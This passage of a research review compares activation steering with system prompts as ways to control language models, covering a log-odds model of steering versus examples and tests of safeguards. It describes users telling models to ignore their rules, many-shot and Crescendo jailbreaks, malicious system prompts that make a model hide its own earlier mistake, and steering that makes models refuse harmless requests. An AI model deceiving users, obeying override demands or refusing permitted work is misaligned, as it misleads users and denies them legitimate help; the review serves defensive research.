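log odds of c = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

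The term with p(c) is the prior, or how likely the persona was before the prompt. The other term measures how much better the prompt fits if the persona is present than if it is absent.

Now let the prompt contain N worked examples, each a question with the answer a psychopath would give. Every example fits c and contradicts c′. If they all counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But earlier research found that each further example adds less, following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply N by N^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1, and the evidence becomes γN^(1−α). The constant γ sets how much the examples count. (Here α describes diminishing returns, and m is the steering strength.)

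Steering enters through the linear representation hypothesis. If the concept has a direction d, and the activation extends a distance β along it, the log odds should rise in a straight line with β. Steering adds m·d to the activation, which raises β by m. This adds a fixed amount, a·m, to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, so steering works like a change in the prior. With b for the log prior odds without steering, the full formula is

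log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Bigelow and colleagues call the result the model's "belief" in the concept. They measure the probability of an answer, and the formula doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs.

### Where the balance tips

Steering and examples conflict when m is negative, because the examples then push towards the persona and steering pushes away from it. The two sides balance when the log odds are zero:

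γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b)

Dividing by γ and raising both sides to the power 1/(1−α) gives the number of examples at the crossover:

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the outer exponent is 2, and the crossover without steering comes at 4² = 16 examples. Steering towards the persona at m = +1 lowers it to 2² = 4, and steering against it at m = −1 raises it to 6² = 36. Because of the diminishing returns, each further step of contrary steering takes more examples to cancel than the last. The step from m = 0 to m = −1 takes 20 more examples, and the step from m = −1 to m = −2 takes another 28, for a total of 64.

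With the same values, the formula gives these probabilities of a psychopathic answer:

| Examples in the prompt | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 98% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

With 16 examples, changing m from +1 to −1 cuts the probability from 88% to 12%. With 100 examples, the same change leaves it at 98%. The change lowers the log odds by 4 in both cases, but a given shift in log odds moves a probability much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. A small change in the prompt or the steering can therefore flip the model's behaviour near the crossover and have no visible effect elsewhere.

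If steering has no effect under a contrary prompt, the reason may therefore be only that the prompt is far from the crossover. This could explain why the effect vanished in the Big Five study, if the description alone had pushed the odds very far towards extraversion.

### How well the formula predicts real models

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked models, "Is the following statement something you would say?" They drew the statements from sets of 1,000, one set for each of five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that agreed with everything wouldn't appear to have adopted the persona. They computed the steering vectors as differences in means.

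They tried 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10 and 25 example counts from 0 to 128. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona and model, leaving out up to three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicting the results at the strengths they had left out.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions for the left-out strengths correlated at 0.98 with the real probabilities, and the predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the real ones. The same two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

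The correlation of 0.98 is easier to achieve than it looks. The models adopted the personas after relatively few examples, so many of the averages are close to 100% and easy to predict. The steering strengths left out of the fit also mostly lie between strengths used in it. The crossover points are a harder test because they fall where the probability changes fastest. Even there, the formula predicts an average over many prompts, and individual prompts may behave differently.

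The formula also worked outside personas. In another test, the examples mislabelled financial news, swapping positive, neutral and negative by a fixed rule, and steering pushed the model towards or away from the swapped labels. The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more examples to learn the swap. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science.

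Those traits start with a higher b, so they need less of a push. This may also partly explain why Rahman and colleagues could override requests more easily when steering towards common libraries. Other values besides b also depend on the concept. Narcissism responded less than the other personas to both steering and examples, which Bigelow and colleagues attribute to a weaker signal for the concept in the model.

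The fit was just as good for Llama-3.1-70B, at 0.98, but this model adopted a persona after only a few examples. A larger γ may explain this. With the invented values above, doubling γ lowers the crossover at m = −1 from 36 examples to 9. If prompts have more effect in larger models and steering doesn't, contrary context will cancel steering sooner in them. That would fit the two results against steering from a 70B model, but the value of a may also change with model size, and one large model isn't enough to tell.

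### Too much steering

In the tests, the formula held only for moderate steering strengths, although taken literally it implies that a large enough m beats any prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the range was about −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two personas. Outside those ranges, even with a very large number of examples, the probability drifted towards 50%, which is chance on a yes/no question, so neither side wins.

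Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, extend the formula to cover this breakdown. They suggest that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region, and that later layers handle them less reliably the further steering pushes them out of it. They multiply the log odds by a factor D, which is close to 1 for moderate steering and falls towards 0:

log odds = (a·m + β)·D(m) + b

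D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

β is what the activation contributed before steering, and b is a constant offset. The steered activation is closest to the normal region at strength m₀. L and p set how quickly D falls on either side of m₀.

Excessive steering lowers D, which multiplies both β and a·m, so it weakens the prompt's contribution as well as its own. Suppose a contrary prompt contributes −6, steering contributes 2 per unit of strength, and b is 0. At strength 5, if D is still 1, the log odds of the steered answer are 10 − 6 = 4, which is a probability of 98%. Doubling the strength to 10 reduces that probability to 80% if D falls to 0.1, because the log odds are then (20 − 6) × 0.1 = 1.4.

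Xu and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using ten AxBench concepts as well as questions about psychopathy and power-seeking. The curves explained more than 95% of the variance in most cases. But each curve can have up to nine adjustable values, since positive and negative steering get their own m₀, L and p. This makes the close fit weaker evidence than Bigelow and colleagues' predictions for steering strengths they had left out of the fitting.

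When the researchers scaled the weight changes from fine-tuning up and down, they got curves of much the same shape, so the initial straight line and later flattening are not unique to steering. This finding doesn't depend on the exact formula.

In other cases steering has no clear effect, as Bigelow and colleagues found for some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. They suggest that the model may represent the concept nonlinearly or not at all, or that their method may have failed to find the direction. In the formula, a is then about zero, and the prompt alone determines the result. The value of a can also be negative. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found "anti-steerable" concepts for which the vector has the reverse effect.

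### From examples to a single instruction

Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples, and their formula has no term for a sentence such as "Do not mention the bridge." An obvious extension, which they didn't test, is to replace the evidence from examples with a fixed contribution k from the instruction:

log odds = a·m + b + k

When an instruction opposes the steering, k is negative, and steering overrides the instruction if a·m is greater than −(b + k). Researchers can get b + k from the unsteered model's answers under that instruction, and a·m from how much steering changes the answers to prompts that contain no instruction about the behavior.

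The earlier invented example of 100 soup recipes shows how such a test would work. On silent prompts, steering raised the share of recipes with a bridge from 1% to 90%, which adds 6.8 to the log odds. Under the ban, the unsteered model mentioned the bridge in 5% of recipes, or log odds of −2.9. If the two contributions add up, the steered model should break the ban in about 98% of recipes, but in the table it did so in 60%. A real result like that would suggest that the ban weakens the steering as well as opposing it. It could also mean that the ban is much stronger for some prompts than for others, because the formula doesn't apply exactly to averages over very different prompts.

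The extension has some theoretical support. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for individual tokens in a simplified mathematical model of steering, whatever the prompt contains. Steering at strength α multiplies the probability of token z by exp(α·M(z)), and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after prompts with the concept minus its average after prompts without it. If an instruction makes "bridge" 1,000 times less likely than "basil", steering reverses that order only when α·M is more than about 6.9 (the natural log of 1,000) higher for "bridge" than for "basil". But the edit feeds directly into the token probabilities in this simplified model, while later layers and later tokens can change its effect in a real one.

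The extension would also explain why steering overrode contrary requests more strongly in Qwen2.5-Coder than in CodeGemma, even though CodeGemma was easier to steer when the prompt contained no relevant request. A written request may have less influence on Qwen2.5-Coder's output.

### Where the vector came from

A vector's effect also depends on the text researchers build it from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 20 targets, including mentioning dogs, sounding angry, refusing and talking nonsense. They read activations from a prompt that requested the behaviour, an answer that showed it, or both together, using either the last token or the average over all tokens. They then steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on unrelated everyday questions.

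An output counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable:

| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Steering vectors taken from answers full of the target behaviour were the weakest. Ye and colleagues conclude that the most useful activations come just before the model produces the behaviour, when the next token depends on it. Once the behaviour is in the text, the activations may only record that it has occurred.

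The researchers checked this with tasks that have one short answer, such as giving the opposite of "big". Vectors from the token just before "small" made models give opposites far more reliably than vectors from text that already contained the answer. The researchers also took a direction from activations just before the behaviour and removed it from the vectors built on prompts and answers. Success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma-2-9B and also dropped in the other two models.

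These rates overstate what to expect in practice, because the researchers chose the best layers and strength for each vector on the same questions they used to measure the rates. When they chose the settings on separate questions, vectors from the last token of the prompt still beat vectors averaged over answers by 20 to 29 percentage points, so the ranking seems reliable for these models and targets.

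Last-token directions steered worst in the Big Five study, though, so the pattern isn't universal. That study used a different method to find its directions and a much larger model, and either difference could explain the result. Bigelow and colleagues also found that a vector built from prompts with many examples was slightly weaker than one built from a single question, once they had scaled both to the same length.

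Ye and colleagues tested steering only on questions that did not conflict with it. If a better source increases *a* in the formula, it should also help steering against a contrary prompt, but that needs testing.

### Which layer and which tokens

Bigelow and colleagues tested every second layer and consistently found one where steering worked best: layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 20 in Gemma-2-9B. Steering usually worked only at that layer or a few others. If an engineer steers at a layer where it has no effect, even a weak prompt will appear to win.

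As for tokens, an edit can be very small and still work. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors for different sets of tokens, learning the strength along with the direction. The prompt-only versions leave the generated tokens alone, but these can still draw on the edited prompt through attention. The table shows the best AxBench concept scores, from 0 to 2, on ten concepts per model:

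| Tokens edited | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All, including generated tokens | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| The whole prompt | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| First two and last two of the prompt | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| Last four of the prompt | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| First four of the prompt | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Editing four well-chosen tokens worked about as well as editing every token. This weakens the idea that personality steering failed just because Frising and Balcells edited only one token. But these prompts averaged 13 to 17 tokens, so four tokens were a large share, and nothing in the prompts opposed the concept.

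Bao and colleagues compared editing four tokens with editing every token, using vectors trained by preference, as in RePS. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the results depended on the model. In Gemma-2-9B, editing every token gave a higher overall steering score, at 0.75 against 0.58. In Qwen2.5-32B, editing four tokens did better, at 1.08 against 0.90. These prompts contained mathematics problems, and Qwen's accuracy on them fell from 97.0% without steering to 79.2% with four tokens edited and 6.9% with every token edited.

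They also had another model add instructions to the prompts to leave the concept out. The preference-trained vectors resisted these instructions best when applied at full strength to every token. Reducing the strength to 80% or 50% didn't remove the trade-off between resisting the instructions and preserving accuracy. Editing only four tokens gave a better balance, but less resistance than the strongest edit to every token.

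This supports the explanation that a contrary prompt can regain influence through unedited tokens. But each version had its own trained direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which tokens were edited. Applying the same vector to different sets of tokens would separate that effect from the effect of the direction, though a vector trained for one set may work badly on another.

### Do prompts and built-in tendencies use the same directions?

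A prompt may also act through directions that steering doesn't change. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, using ten basic human values from psychology, such as security, tradition and achievement. They collected answers to 26,334 real user questions, with no system prompt and with one telling the model to prioritise a value. In each condition, they took the difference in means between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't. The answers without a system prompt gave an "intrinsic" vector for the value, and the answers with one gave a "prompted" vector.

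The two vectors for a value partly overlapped. To find out whether the rest mattered, the researchers removed from each vector the part that lay along the other and steered Qwen2.5-7B with what was left. These are the average increases in how strongly the model expressed the values, over five languages:

| Vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free text, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
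| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

With the overlap removed, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect on the questionnaire, and the intrinsic vector kept 27%. In free text, both kept about half. The prompted vector clearly contains something extra, but its advantage is large only when the model picks from fixed answers.

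Part of this extra component is the same for every value. Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from the matching prompted one, and the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The researchers interpret the common part as a general tendency to comply with instructions. Consistent with this, steering along this common part made models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations more often. It made little difference to tasks that seemed beyond the models, such as strict JSON formatting.

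If instructions have a separate route, steering against a model's built-in tendency may leave much of an instruction's effect in place. An engineer would then do better to build the vector from prompts that request the behaviour, so that the vector also covers the direction the instruction uses. Rahman and colleagues built their vectors this way, which may partly explain why the vectors overrode so many requests. Han and colleagues didn't steer against a prompt that asked for a value, so their results make this explanation plausible but don't test it.

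## Does steering hold when someone uses the prompt to cancel a safeguard?

A developer who wants a model to avoid a concept can forbid it in the system prompt or steer the model away from it. A user can then try to bring the concept back through their own prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested both safeguards against such attempts, using their RePS vectors for steering. The system prompt worked better when users simply asked for the concept, but steering worked better when they also told the model to ignore its rules.

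### Asking for the forbidden concept

In the ordinary test, the user's request calls for a concept and the safeguard has to keep it out of the response. For the prompt safeguard, another model wrote a system prompt for each concept, telling Gemma to leave it out even if that meant not answering the question. For the steering safeguard, the researchers reused the vectors they had trained to introduce concepts, but applied them with negative strength.

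These are the suppression scores, which run from 0 to 2 and also count fluency and relevance to the request:

| Test set | System prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.205 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.100 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.834 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.297 | 1.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.258 | 1.031 |

The users in this test explicitly ask for what the safeguard forbids, and the system prompt still works better than steering on every set. So a conflict with the user's request isn't enough to make steering the better choice.

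Training on preferences helped only in the larger models. On the two Gemma-3 models, the RePS vectors scored about 0.1 higher than vectors trained only to make text with the concept more likely, but they scored slightly lower on all four Gemma-2 sets.

### Telling the model to ignore its rules

For the harder test, Wu, Yu and colleagues used the 20 concepts that a program can score, which are like formatting rules, such as writing only in capital letters or answering in Spanish. The safeguard had to stop the model from following these rules. The user's message asked for the forbidden format and told the model to ignore any instruction against it. The researchers tried putting the system prompt before the user's message and after it.

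They also ran the same 20 rules without the instruction to ignore them, which shows how much that instruction changed:

| Model and safeguard | Ordinary request | Request to ignore the rule | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, system prompt first | 0.769 | 0.427 | 56% |
| 12B, system prompt last | 0.815 | 0.171 | 21% |
| 12B, steering | 1.104 | 0.870 | 79% |
| 27B, system prompt first | 0.774 | 0.275 | 36% |
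| 27B, system prompt last | 0.815 | 0.135 | 17% |
| 27B, steering | 0.960 | 0.734 | 76% |

Steering scored twice as high as the better system prompt on the 12B model and 2.7 times as high on the 27B model. Part of that lead existed before anyone attacked the safeguard, so the last column is the fairest measure of robustness. Steering did better there too. If anything, the column understates its advantage, because the researchers chose the steering strength using the ordinary requests, which probably inflated steering's score on them.

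Steering still lost about a quarter of its score, and 0.734 is a low result on a scale that goes up to 2.

Wu, Yu and colleagues report that steering was also more robust than prompting on the 2B and 9B models, though its scores under attack depended heavily on the layer. Steering at the earlier layer scored 0.808 on the 2B model and 0.952 on the 9B model. At the later layer, it scored 0.557 and 0.518.

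On the 12B model, steering enforced bans on foreign languages, emojis and exclamation marks well, but bans on the passive voice, the past tense and blank lines between paragraphs badly. The researchers suggest that the first group is further from how the model normally writes, so the vector learned more from the training examples. The scoring programs probably also contributed, because they count a single past-tense verb, passive verb or blank line as a complete failure, and an ordinary answer of any real length will contain at least one of these.

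Steering can change the form of an answer without changing how the model describes it. In one sample, a user wrote in capitals to ask for instructions on wrapping a present, and wanted the answer in only capital letters too. The steered model said it would write a guide "using all capital letters", then wrote it in ordinary mixed case.

### Why better instruction-followers gave way more easily

Wu, Yu and colleagues found that the attack worked better on larger models. They attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including an instruction to ignore the system prompt. The developer's rule and the user's attempt to cancel it are both text, so training a model to follow written instructions strengthens both. If the model doesn't reliably rank the developer above the user, a more direct demand from the user can override the developer's rule.

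The scores for the 12B and 27B models fit this explanation. Without the attack, system prompts scored about the same on both models, roughly 0.77 when placed first and 0.815 when placed last, so the 27B model wasn't generally worse at following them. With the attack, the system prompt placed first kept 56% of its score on the 12B model but only 36% on the 27B model, while steering kept about the same share on both. The user's demand seems to have cancelled more of the written rule's effect in the larger model, but not much more of the steering's. However, two models from one family are a small sample, and the researchers didn't separately measure how well each one follows instructions.

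On ordinary requests, a rule scored slightly higher when it came after the user's message than before it. Under attack, it did much worse there, perhaps because the sample attack tells the model to ignore any instructions that come after it.

Bao and colleagues saw the same weakness in the reverse of this test, where the developer wants a concept in the output and the user instructs the model to leave it out. In preliminary experiments, the developer's prompt did worse after those instructions than before them, with overall scores close to zero.

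### Burying the rule under examples

A user can also fill the prompt with examples of an assistant breaking the rule. Wu, Yu and colleagues did this to Gemma-3-12B with up to 200 questions and answers, all using the forbidden format, plus instructions to ignore other rules. They compared steering against system prompts placed first or last, some of which included examples of correct behaviour. Because the prompts were long, they steered only the last 100 prompt tokens and the answer tokens.

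As the number of examples grew, steering did much better than a system prompt placed first, and about as well as one placed last. Adding more examples didn't make the answers less fluent or relevant. A drawback of placing the system prompt last was that, under this attack, models often repeated its contents before answering. In one published sample from Gemma-3-27B, the answer begins with a promise to stick to lowercase, which reveals the rule to the attacker.

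This is consistent with the formula from Bigelow and colleagues. The formula predicts that enough examples will overcome any moderate amount of steering, but the number needed rises quickly with the steering strength. With the invented values used earlier (a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5), steering at m = −5 holds until the prompt contains 14² = 196 examples, so a test that stops at 200 could end just as the examples begin to outweigh the steering. To check the prediction, researchers would have to keep adding examples, or reduce the strength, until steering failed.

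The formula also treats a system prompt as a fixed influence that examples can outweigh, which fits the poor results when the system prompt came first. It has no term for text order, so it can't explain why the same kind of rule worked when it came last.

### Turning a safety prompt into a vector

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, compared prompting and steering on 48 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Their method, Steering Target Atoms, builds a vector from SAE features. They ran the model on questions paired with a safe and an unsafe answer, and kept the features that were active more strongly and more often on the safe answers. They summed these features' directions, giving more weight to features that differed more between safe and unsafe answers, and added the result to the activations at one layer.

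These are their results for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, with accuracy on a test of school mathematics as a check for damage:

| Safeguard | Attacks that failed | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| Safety prompt written by hand | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Safety prompt written by a model | 75.6% | 75.7% |
| Steering, difference in means | 91.5% | 75.2% |
| Steering Target Atoms | 95.8% | 71.7% |

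Both kinds of steering clearly beat both prompts. Plain difference in means produced most of the improvement, with almost no loss in mathematics. Selecting SAE features stopped another 4% of the attacks and lowered the mathematics score by about the same amount.

The prompts may have been poorly worded, since nobody can try every possible wording. Wang and colleagues therefore converted the prompts into vectors by recording the activation at a blank space after the safety prompt and subtracting the activation at a blank space with no prompt before it. These vectors stopped clearly more attacks than the prompts they came from.

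This is good evidence that steering can be stronger than a prompt with the same content. However, the vector may have worked better only because it was a stronger intervention overall, since the researchers didn't match the two for their effect on ordinary requests. They found that the model paid more attention to the harmful question under steering than under prompting, and suggest that jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from that question. They didn't test whether the extra attention causes the refusals.

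The share of failed attacks is also a flawed measure, because an attack fails whenever the model can't write anything useful. When Wang and colleagues steered very hard towards unsafe answers, at strengths below −8, the share went back up to 100% because the model produced only repetitive text. The results in the table don't have this problem, since fluency stayed normal. But the researchers didn't report how many harmless requests the steered model refused, and a model that refuses everything would also score 100%.

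### When the system prompt is the attack

A safeguard sometimes has to overcome the developer's own instructions, for example if an attacker has rewritten the system prompt. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*.

In the honesty test, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about that work. The malicious version of the prompt ends with an instruction to deflect, and the honest version ends with an instruction to report truthfully. A judge model scored 112 answers from 0 to 100 for honesty, treating omissions as dishonest. The second test used 40 messages from distressed users and a system prompt that made the model dismissive, and the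 judge scored the answers for compassion.

The researchers trained a classifier to separate activations from good and bad answers, and used the direction it had learned as the steering vector v, with length one. The classifier also supplied a boundary m between the two kinds of activation. They then steered in three ways. The simplest adds the same amount of v to every token. The other two leave a token alone unless its value along v, written ρ, is below m. The fixed-target method then sets that value to a chosen point on the good side. The mirror method moves the token further the worse it was to begin with:

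h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

If m is 0 and α is 1, a token at −3 moves to +3 and a token at +2 stays where it is. The honesty test used α = 4, which would move the token at −3 to +21.

| Model and trait | Malicious prompt | Constant push | Fixed target | Mirror | Good prompt, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 | 93 |
| Llama, compassion | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 | 81 |
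| Qwen, honesty | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 | 94 |
| Qwen, compassion | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 | 83 |

Steering with the best method for each case closed 77% of the honesty gap between the malicious and good prompts on Llama and 78% on Qwen. It closed 95% and 92% of the compassion gap, respectively. The steered answers scored between 87 and 95 for coherence, compared with 94 or 95 under the good prompts. Llama's average honesty score rose from the range for actively hiding the mistake to the range for disclosing it with minor hedging.

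Herbster and colleagues chose the best layers and strengths from the same results they report, which may inflate these figures a little. They also built the vector from the same kind of malicious prompt they later tested it against. But on MASK, a separate benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe, the vector with the same settings still raised Llama's share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

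The effect also lasted through longer conversations. In the honesty test, a simulated user pressed the model about a different part of its failure in each of five turns, and all three methods kept it about as honest as the good prompt did. In ten-turn conversations with distressed users, the constant push made the answers increasingly repetitive and less coherent. The mirror method avoided this problem.

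Steering was much less effective when Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer and left the prompt's tokens unchanged. Llama's honesty scores reached only 38 to 42, instead of 62 to 77. For the constant push, they used the same vector, layer and strength in both versions, so the difference must come from which tokens they edited. They suggest that editing the prompt's tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write.

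This strengthens the case that Frising and Balcells' personality steering failed because it left the description in the prompt unedited. They used the same Llama model, so model size alone can't explain why steering sometimes fails to override a prompt.

Restoring honesty also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The score dropped from 82.2% to 65.8% with the fixed target for honesty switched on, because ordinary text often fell on the wrong side of the boundary and the method pushed it too. The mirror method kept the score at 78.9% but restored less honesty. Under compassion steering, the mirror method barely lowered the score.

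### Steering towards obedience itself

An engineer might try to steer the model towards obeying its system prompt in general, instead of building a vector for each rule. Zeng (2025) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Who is In Charge?*, and it didn't work.

The idea came from an earlier finding about how models handle two incompatible instructions. They often fail to put the system's instruction ahead of the user's, but they quite reliably follow an instruction attributed to a majority of professionals over one attributed to a minority. Zeng averaged the activations at the end of each kind of prompt and subtracted the system–user average from the majority–minority average. Adding this difference to the activations on a system–user prompt was meant to give the system's instruction the authority of a majority.

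Zeng tried strong steering on a few pairs of prompts and then swapped the roles:

| System's instruction | User's instruction | Result of strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 words | At least 30 words | Shorter answer |
| At least 30 words | Fewer than 5 words | Shorter answer |
| Use "like" at least 10 times | Use "like" fewer than 2 times | "Like" 20 times |
| Use "like" fewer than 2 times | Use "like" at least 10 times | "Like" 339 times |

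Steering pushed towards the same kind of output whether the system or the user had asked for it, so it supported the system in one version of each pair and the user in the other. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of who gives the instruction. The workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* adds that the vector may boost whichever instruction the model was already more likely to follow. Random directions had similar effects in some cases.

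Damage explains these outputs at least as well as obedience does. The 339 uses of "like" come from one repeated phrase. Asked for the capital of China, the model at strength 8 said it was happy to give a detailed answer but gave none, and at strength 10 it wrote an ungrammatical sentence. A short or repetitive answer will look like obedience if one of the instructions asks for it. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations, but under both, steering failed to put the system first.

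Zeng's other measurements suggest why. Classifiers can predict from the model's activations which of two instructions it will follow. The directions the classifiers use for system–user conflicts are almost perpendicular to those for majority–minority conflicts, with cosine similarities between −0.03 and 0.04 at the layer Zeng steered. A vector built from majorities may therefore contain little that affects how much authority the model gives a system prompt.

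The successful safeguards avoid this problem because they don't depend on who gives the instruction. A vector that pushes away from telephone numbers does so whether the request for them comes from the system prompt or the user. But the engineer needs a separate vector for each behaviour and has to know in advance which behaviours to control.

### Would a fine-tuned rule do better?

None of these studies ran the same attacks on both a fine-tuned constraint and a steering vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues had already trained LoRA and LoReFT versions of their concepts, but they tested only the vectors for suppression and list this as a limitation.

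Wang and colleagues' results for two versions of Gemma-2-9B come closest to a comparison. The chat version has been fine-tuned for safety, and the base version hasn't. On the jailbreaks, the chat model without steering resisted 70.4% of attacks, and the base model with Steering Target Atoms resisted 89.9%. On a second test, in which ordinary-looking text openings can lead a model to continue with toxic text, the chat model did better, scoring 97.4% to the steered base model's 77.0%.

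This is only a rough guide. The base model resisted 62.3% of the jailbreaks without any safeguard, probably in part because it follows instructions poorly, including harmful ones. General safety training also has to cover far more than the attacks in one collection, whereas the researchers built the vector specifically to separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

Herbster and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study in which fine-tuning worked better than steering for honesty. They attribute the weak steering result to the data used to build the vector and the choice of layer. Their own vector reduced dishonesty on MASK by about 60%, compared with 15% in the earlier study. But they didn't fine-tune a model for comparison, so it's unclear whether a well-made vector would beat well-made training.

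Fine-tuning could also directly target how the model ranks instructions, which Zeng's vector failed to change. Zeng describes earlier work that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on invented conflicts to prioritize the more privileged instruction. This made the model more robust to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. This training would be the natural method to compare with steering in the test with 20 rules, since it keeps the convenience of writing a rule in plain language and is meant to fix the weakness that let users cancel it.

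## What would it take to use forced features as a safety control?

A company that runs a chemistry tutor might steer it away from explaining explosives. A user can't undo this by typing "ignore your rules", because the steering doesn't depend on the model accepting an instruction. But the steering also blocks a quarry's safety trainer with a legitimate question about misfired charges, and a sentence in the system prompt may not be enough to make an exception for her, since text can't easily override the steering.

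In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. As an invented example, suppose it adds 4 to the log odds of a refusal. If a jailbreak has cut the chance of a refusal to 12%, steering raises it to 88%. But if the model also refuses a harmless question 12% of the time because it sounds dangerous, steering raises that to 88% too. Harmless requests are largely unaffected only if the model almost never refuses them. For example, a refusal rate of 0.03% rises to about 2%. A usable safeguard has to raise the log odds of a refusal more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, which constant steering can't do by itself.

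### The price of a refusal feature that is always on

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the side effects of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 SAE features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. Then they clamped each feature in turn, tested it on 250 prompts, and kept the one that raised refusals most.

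The main test used WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions. MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems served as checks for damage:

| Safeguard | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
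| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused almost every harmful prompt and two thirds of the harmless ones. Clamping at 12 raised the log odds of refusal by about 2.8 for harmful prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones. These figures are rough because they come from averages over very different prompts, but they give no sign that clamping the feature selectively increased refusals of harmful prompts.

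The system prompt wasn't selective either, though it changed much less. But on XSTest, it raised the refusal rate on harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, from 21.6% to 55.2%. Steering with the feature clamped at 12 raised it only to 45.6%.

O'Brien and colleagues also used an attack called Crescendo, in which another model moves gradually from innocent questions to a harmful request over as many as ten turns. The attack succeeded in 55.9% of conversations without a safeguard, 32.6% with the feature clamped at 12, and 29.4% with the system prompt. The system prompt did slightly better than clamping and barely reduced accuracy, but this comparison deserves little weight. In another of the paper's tables, 71.2% of the attacks succeeded against what appears to be the same system prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues see such differences as a sign of how hard it is to rely on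 a model as judge.

The strangest result is that the steered model lost accuracy without refusing any benchmark questions. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than the others. Running the activations through the SAE without clamping anything lowered MMLU accuracy by only about two points, so the clamping caused most of the loss. The loss wasn't specific to refusal, since amplifying a philosophy feature could lower accuracy even more. With that feature amplified, the model answered a question about the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles by crediting them to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing".

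Milder steering can do much less damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature at 1.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 72.8% and refusals of harmless ones from 3.1% to 6.9%. MMLU fell by 2.4 points, and the mathematics score did not fall. The useful range was limited, however, because clamping at 3.0 cut the mathematics score to 7.1%.

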